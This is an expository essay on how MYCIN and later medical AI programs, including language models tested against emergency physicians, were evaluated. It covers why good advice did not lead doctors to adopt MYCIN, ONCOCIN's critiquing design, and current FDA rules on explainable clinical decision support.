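The third study reported both standards, and the prescribers rank differently under each. Faculty 5 had the lowest rating of the specialists but never missed a treatable organism, while Faculty 1, the highest-rated human, missed one. The hospital's doctors never missed one either, but often because they prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Judging treatment only by whether it covered the organism would reward this overprescribing, even though unnecessary drugs expose patients to side effects and further infections.

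The group's other advice follows from problems in the first two tests. Evaluators should give human experts the same test as the program, because a score of 75 percent means little without a human score to compare it with. They should also ask busy judges only two or three important questions. With a shorter form, the third study took less than half as long as the second.

A rule added to fix a mistake found in testing can interact with older rules and worsen the program's answers to cases it used to handle well. The group recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning all of them after every change, a practice programmers now call regression testing.

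Much of this guidance comes from Shortliffe. The chapter credits his contribution to *Building Expert Systems*, a 1983 book, and bases its stages of development on a 1975 discussion by Shortliffe and Davis. There are nine stages:

1. Design the system and set its long-range goals, including how to measure success.
2. Build a prototype to show that the approach is feasible.
3. Refine it on informal test cases, with feedback from experts and users.
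4. Formally evaluate the quality of its advice.
5. Formally evaluate whether the intended users find it acceptable.
6. Run it for an extended period in one real setting.
7. Study its effects and usefulness on a large scale.
8. Change the program so that it can be widely distributed.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance and updates.

The order of the stages helps isolate the causes of failure. If users reject a system at the fifth stage after it passed the fourth, its builders can look for causes other than the quality of its advice. Many systems never got past the third stage, MYCIN stopped after the fourth, and by 1984 essentially no system had gone through a formal test of the fifth.

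### Blinded tests of language models

Researchers now run similar tests on language models. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model dates from December 2024, and newer ones have since replaced it. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points, from the first nurse's assessment to admission. At the nurse's assessment, o1's list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6 percent and the physicians at 78.9 and 69.7 percent.

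This design follows several of the MYCIN lessons. The physicians took the same test as the model, from the same records, and the graders did not know whose list of diagnoses they were reading. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that the researchers reduced each list to bare diagnoses and spelled out the abbreviations so that writing style would not reveal the source. The disguise worked, since the two graders answered "can't tell" in 84 and 94 percent of cases when asked to guess. The researchers also drew their cases at random from a two-week period, which the MYCIN group had not done.

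The gold standard was different too. Two physicians read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. Comparing answers with what turned out to be true works better here because the model only had to name the disease, not choose a treatment. But the same two physicians then graded the lists, and both had helped write the study, whereas MYCIN's judges came from other institutions. The two physicians gave the same score 54 percent of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51. A rough calculation from the MYCIN figures gives a kappa of about 0.2 for its judges, although the two sets of judges were answering different questions.

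Brodeur and colleagues trace the practice of testing with difficult cases to a 1959 article by Ledley and Lusted. They cite a 1977 conference paper by Shortliffe as part of the later work, but do not name MYCIN or cite its blinded study. They describe their emergency room experiment as a proof of concept and call for trials in patient care. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey also stressed that the model had offered second opinions, not made decisions in real time or managed patients. The experiment is still at the fourth stage on the MYCIN group's list.

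Judges can form beliefs about the source of advice even when it is hidden. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians compared diagnostic discussions by an AI system called CaBot with experts' discussions of the same cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the source correctly in only 26 percent of 62 trials. Random guessing would have given about 50 percent, so the physicians seem to have noticed a consistent difference but attributed it to the wrong source. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher, and it is hard to know how much of that came from mistaking them for a human expert's work. MYCIN's judges had not been told that a computer was involved, so they could not make this mistake.

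Choosing antibiotics, MYCIN's task, is still difficult to score. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of recent studies, found that models agreed with specialists about 50 percent of the time on average. It is hard to tell whether that is a poor result without knowing how often the specialists agreed with one another. One study in the review evaluated models and experts on the same 84 blood culture cases and found that the models made harmful or inadequate recommendations in 13 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the experts.

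## Why good advice was not enough for doctors to use it

MYCIN's builders had planned from the start to test the program on hospital wards, but they never did. They stopped work on its knowledge of infectious disease in 1978, even though their studies had shown that its advice was good. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote that they had naively begun with a "better mousetrap" theory of how technology spreads, assuming that other people would put a program into use if it performed well on an important problem.

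Some of their reasons for stopping had little to do with doctors. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, two of the project's physicians, Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford, and the researchers had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design that they preferred to work on in a new system. But the program was running, and they could have tested it in a clinic with little extra effort. They didn't because they were sure doctors would find it unacceptable. The obstacles they listed are informed predictions, since no group of doctors ever tried MYCIN on the wards and rejected it.

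### Obstacles that better computers could remove

To get MYCIN's advice on prescribing an antibiotic, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. The number of questions grew as the group added rules. The program ran on a shared research computer and paused between questions when the machine was busy, so a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. Doctors would rather have phoned a specialist and talked the case over.

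Many of the questions were about laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. The group considered linking the machines but decided the expense was not justified for a research program. A research computer could not have given doctors reliable service anyway.

Hospitals also lacked the equipment to run MYCIN themselves. It was written in Interlisp, a version of LISP that ran on the large machines of computer science laboratories. The group had just seen how much work it took to move part of DENDRAL to another language and did not want to do the same for MYCIN.

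Doctors could not volunteer information either. If they knew that one finding was crucial, they had to wait for the program to ask about it. This was because the group had chosen backward chaining, largely to avoid having to interpret free English. With backward chaining, the program controlled the conversation and could ask questions that needed only a word or two in reply. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, built an extension that let the user begin by describing the patient, but it never worked well enough to include. Buchanan and Shortliffe pointed out that MYCIN eventually asked about everything it considered relevant, so in a logical sense nothing was lost, but that would not have comforted a doctor who could see that a line of questioning was unproductive.

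Better technology has dealt with most of this. By 1984, smaller and cheaper machines could run Interlisp, and PUFF, the lung function program built from MYCIN's empty shell, took its data directly from the instruments. Language models now accept a description of a patient in ordinary prose. But hardware alone can't connect a program to hospital records, which also have to use consistent terms that the program can interpret.

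### Obstacles that remained

Studies had shown that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but most physicians were satisfied with their own choices and saw no reason to ask for help. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought that doctors at a teaching hospital might need less help than others, or might not want it. They found themselves designing a program for doctors outside the universities, whom they did not meet day to day.

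The consultation format made this worse because it put the program in the role of expert and had the doctor ask a machine for help. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought this might be acceptable in some professions but was "difficult to sell" in medicine.

MYCIN covered only a few kinds of infection, so doctors would have had to learn a demanding program for help with just those. The group could not get the money to broaden it. Agencies interested in patient care wanted finished programs, and seemed to believe that copying textbook sentences into rules would give a program clinical expertise. Other agencies accepted that the work was still research, but the group could not persuade them to pay for both the medicine and the AI, so it split its proposals into a medical part and an AI part. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the AI part won funding, and the money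 went to successors such as EMYCIN and NEOMYCIN.

A program in routine use would also have needed constant upkeep. In the five years after work on MYCIN stopped, a new generation of cephalosporin antibiotics changed the treatment of several common infections, and the unchanged program's advice went out of date.

### What physicians said they wanted

The group had long believed that doctors rejected earlier, purely statistical programs mainly because the programs could not explain their advice. They admitted they could not prove this without a controlled study in a working clinic. In 1980 they took the easier step of asking doctors what they wanted.

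Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, reported the answers of 146 physicians. (The 1984 book elsewhere gives the number as 200.) Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on AI in medicine. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated local doctors who answered a mailed questionnaire, out of 149 who received it. The questionnaire asked which of eight uses of computers the doctors would accept, what effects they expected consultation programs to have, and what such programs should be able to do. The doctors rated 15 statements of the last kind on a scale from −2 to +2. These are some of the average ratings:

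| What a consultation program should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show common sense | 0.75 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Respond to speech, with no typing | 0.26 |
| Never make a mistake in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

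The doctors cared most about explanation and did not insist on perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program that did as well as a human expert, provided it also interacted well with them.

The low ratings for ease of use and for avoiding typing are harder to reconcile with the group's decision to keep MYCIN off the wards, which it made in large part because the typed consultation was slow. People filling in a questionnaire may not appreciate how burdensome it is to type 50 answers with patients waiting. Nearly half of the respondents had never used a computer.

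The survey shows what these doctors thought they would value, but not what they would have done, because nobody had to choose between, say, a fast program without explanations and a slow one with them. The respondents were also not typical, since almost all were academics or had ties to a university. Teach and Shortliffe cautioned in a footnote that they could not generalize with certainty to the whole country, although they saw no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently. Doctors in private practice, for whom many of these programs were intended, were less optimistic about the programs' effects than academics were.

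The doctors' demands also depended on what they had recently heard. Half of the tutorial's participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and their average demand rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though the order of importance stayed the same. The order also held across different groups of physicians, and this stability is the best evidence in the survey that explanation mattered to them. Teach and Shortliffe went further and wrote that doctors would clearly reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate, although no one in the study had been offered such a program.

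Some evidence goes against that stronger claim. In *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, a commentary on MYCIN's certainty factors, Wyatt (1999) cited a simple program from Leeds that used Bayes' theorem to help diagnose abdominal pain. In 12 hospitals it halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery. Buchanan had thought that statistical programs of this kind taught their users little. Wyatt cited the program to show that Bayesian methods could work in practice, and the doctors might still have liked to see reasons. Even so, the result suggests that a program can improve care without explaining its advice as MYCIN did.

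### Who answers for the advice

The group based its case for explanation on doctors' responsibilities as well as their preferences. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, they argued that doctors are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of their actions. A doctor who acts on a program's advice must therefore understand the advice and its basis well enough to accept that responsibility. Buchanan and Shortliffe added in the book's last chapter that a doctor who does not understand the possible causes of a problem and the alternative treatments may be legally negligent.

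Taken literally, this standard would rule out much of ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Teach and Shortliffe themselves cited the CT scanner as a technology that doctors had readily accepted. Few of those doctors could have followed the mathematics that turns X-ray measurements into a picture. Doctors can use such things responsibly because other people have tested them and found out how often and in what circumstances they fail. On this view, a doctor needs good evidence that a program is reliable and a clear idea of its limits, but does not need to follow its reasoning.

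But unlike a scan, treatment advice is a judgment about what to do for one patient, and it can go wrong by leaving something out. The doctors of the four-month-old baby could not have learned from a high score in a blinded evaluation that MYCIN did not cover urinary infections. To catch such an omission, a doctor has to know which findings and diseases the program took into account. That requires less than understanding all of its reasoning, and a plain list might show it better than a chain of rules.

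The argument also depends on doctors using the explanations they are given. A tired doctor may approve a sensible-looking recommendation without checking it, and is still just as responsible for the result. Checking a recommendation from MYCIN meant typing more commands in a session that was already too long.

### ONCOCIN and the critiquing approach

The group designed its next medical program around the clinic's routine. ONCOCIN, which it began in July 1979, helped cancer specialists give chemotherapy under experimental treatment plans called protocols. The protocol documents already contained much of the knowledge the program needed. For the first version, the group avoided difficult research problems such as reasoning with uncertain evidence.

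At each visit, the specialists already filled in a paper form, the flow sheet, with the patient's test results and drug doses. ONCOCIN displayed the same form on a screen, so using the program replaced a task instead of adding one. Doctors could fill in the items in any order and leave most of them blank. They entered data on a 21-key pad with numbers arranged like those on a push-button telephone. By the time they finished, the program had usually worked out its recommendation, which they could accept or change. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that doctors spent 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal, after one half-hour training session.

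Stanford's oncology clinic began using ONCOCIN in May 1981, and the doctors soon found faults that the designers had not foreseen. The program interrupted them with extra questions and required them to justify even slight dose changes, including those made only to suit the available pill sizes. The designers fixed both problems. They also added a printer that produced a progress note for each visit, which immediately made the program more attractive to doctors because they no longer had to dictate the notes.

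None of these changes made the medical advice more accurate. But ONCOCIN offered both convenience and explanation, so its use is not proof that convenience matters more. A panel on the screen briefly explained the recommended dose without the doctor having to ask. Oncologists had also helped design the program, and a data manager was on hand whenever it was running, which are advantages few other programs would have. In 1984 it still covered only some of the clinic's patients.

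Curt Langlotz and Shortliffe then adapted ONCOCIN to critique a doctor's own plan. The doctor first entered the intended treatment. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the program interrupted only if that plan was significantly worse than the one it would have recommended. A footnote in the human engineering chapter gives a slightly different account, in which the program gave advice only when the doctor asked. The difference matters because a program that waits for a request cannot catch a mistake the doctor does not suspect.

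Critiquing makes asking a machine for help less awkward, and it fits the argument about responsibility well. The doctor has already thought the case through, and the program has to explain only its disagreements. The risk is that a doctor will take a lack of criticism as approval, even when the program offers none because the problem lies outside its knowledge.

### Later trials and current rules

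By the 1990s, writers on medical computing had largely given up on MYCIN's style of consultation. Wyatt wrote that such programs "patronised their users" and could not use data stored elsewhere. He welcomed the decline of what critics called the "Greek Oracle" model and wanted programs to draw on electronic patient records.

Wyatt also thought that builders had often picked the wrong problem. He cited a review of 68 randomized trials of decision-support programs. Programs that advised on treatment or prevention improved medical practice in 33 of 45 trials, while those that advised on diagnosis did so in one of five. Five trials are too few to support a firm conclusion, and MYCIN advised on both diagnosis and treatment. His example of a program for chest pain is perhaps more telling. It made little difference in an emergency room because the delays there came mostly from a shortage of beds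 in the cardiac unit.

US law now includes a version of the responsibility argument. A 2016 act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is meant to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that fails the conditions is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

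FDA's nonbinding recommendations in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explain how a developer can meet this condition. The agency recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies. This information resembles the evidence that doctors rely on when they prescribe a drug they cannot fully explain. The agency also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data about the individual patient, which helps doctors notice when a particular case may be an exception.

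The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. The FDA reasons that doctors facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify for the exemption.

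One of the FDA's examples, which is close to MYCIN's task, is software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against such software if it meets the other conditions. MYCIN itself might not have qualified, because it advised on severe infections that doctors often have to start treating before the laboratory results arrive.

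Generative AI has reopened the question of who should be responsible. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the groups believe the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The MYCIN group had put the responsibility on the doctor, who could at least look up the rule behind a recommendation. A doctor cannot inspect a language model this way, which strengthens the providers' case. But a developer can test only how a model performs across many patients. Whoever is legally liable, the doctor still has to judge whether the advice suits a particular patient, and needs to know what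 the advice was based on to do so.

These comments show what providers want from regulators, but neither they nor the 1980 survey shows whether a lack of explanations keeps doctors from using AI. A better test would be to give doctors in a working clinic the same program with and without explanations, then record how often they use it and how many of its mistakes they catch.
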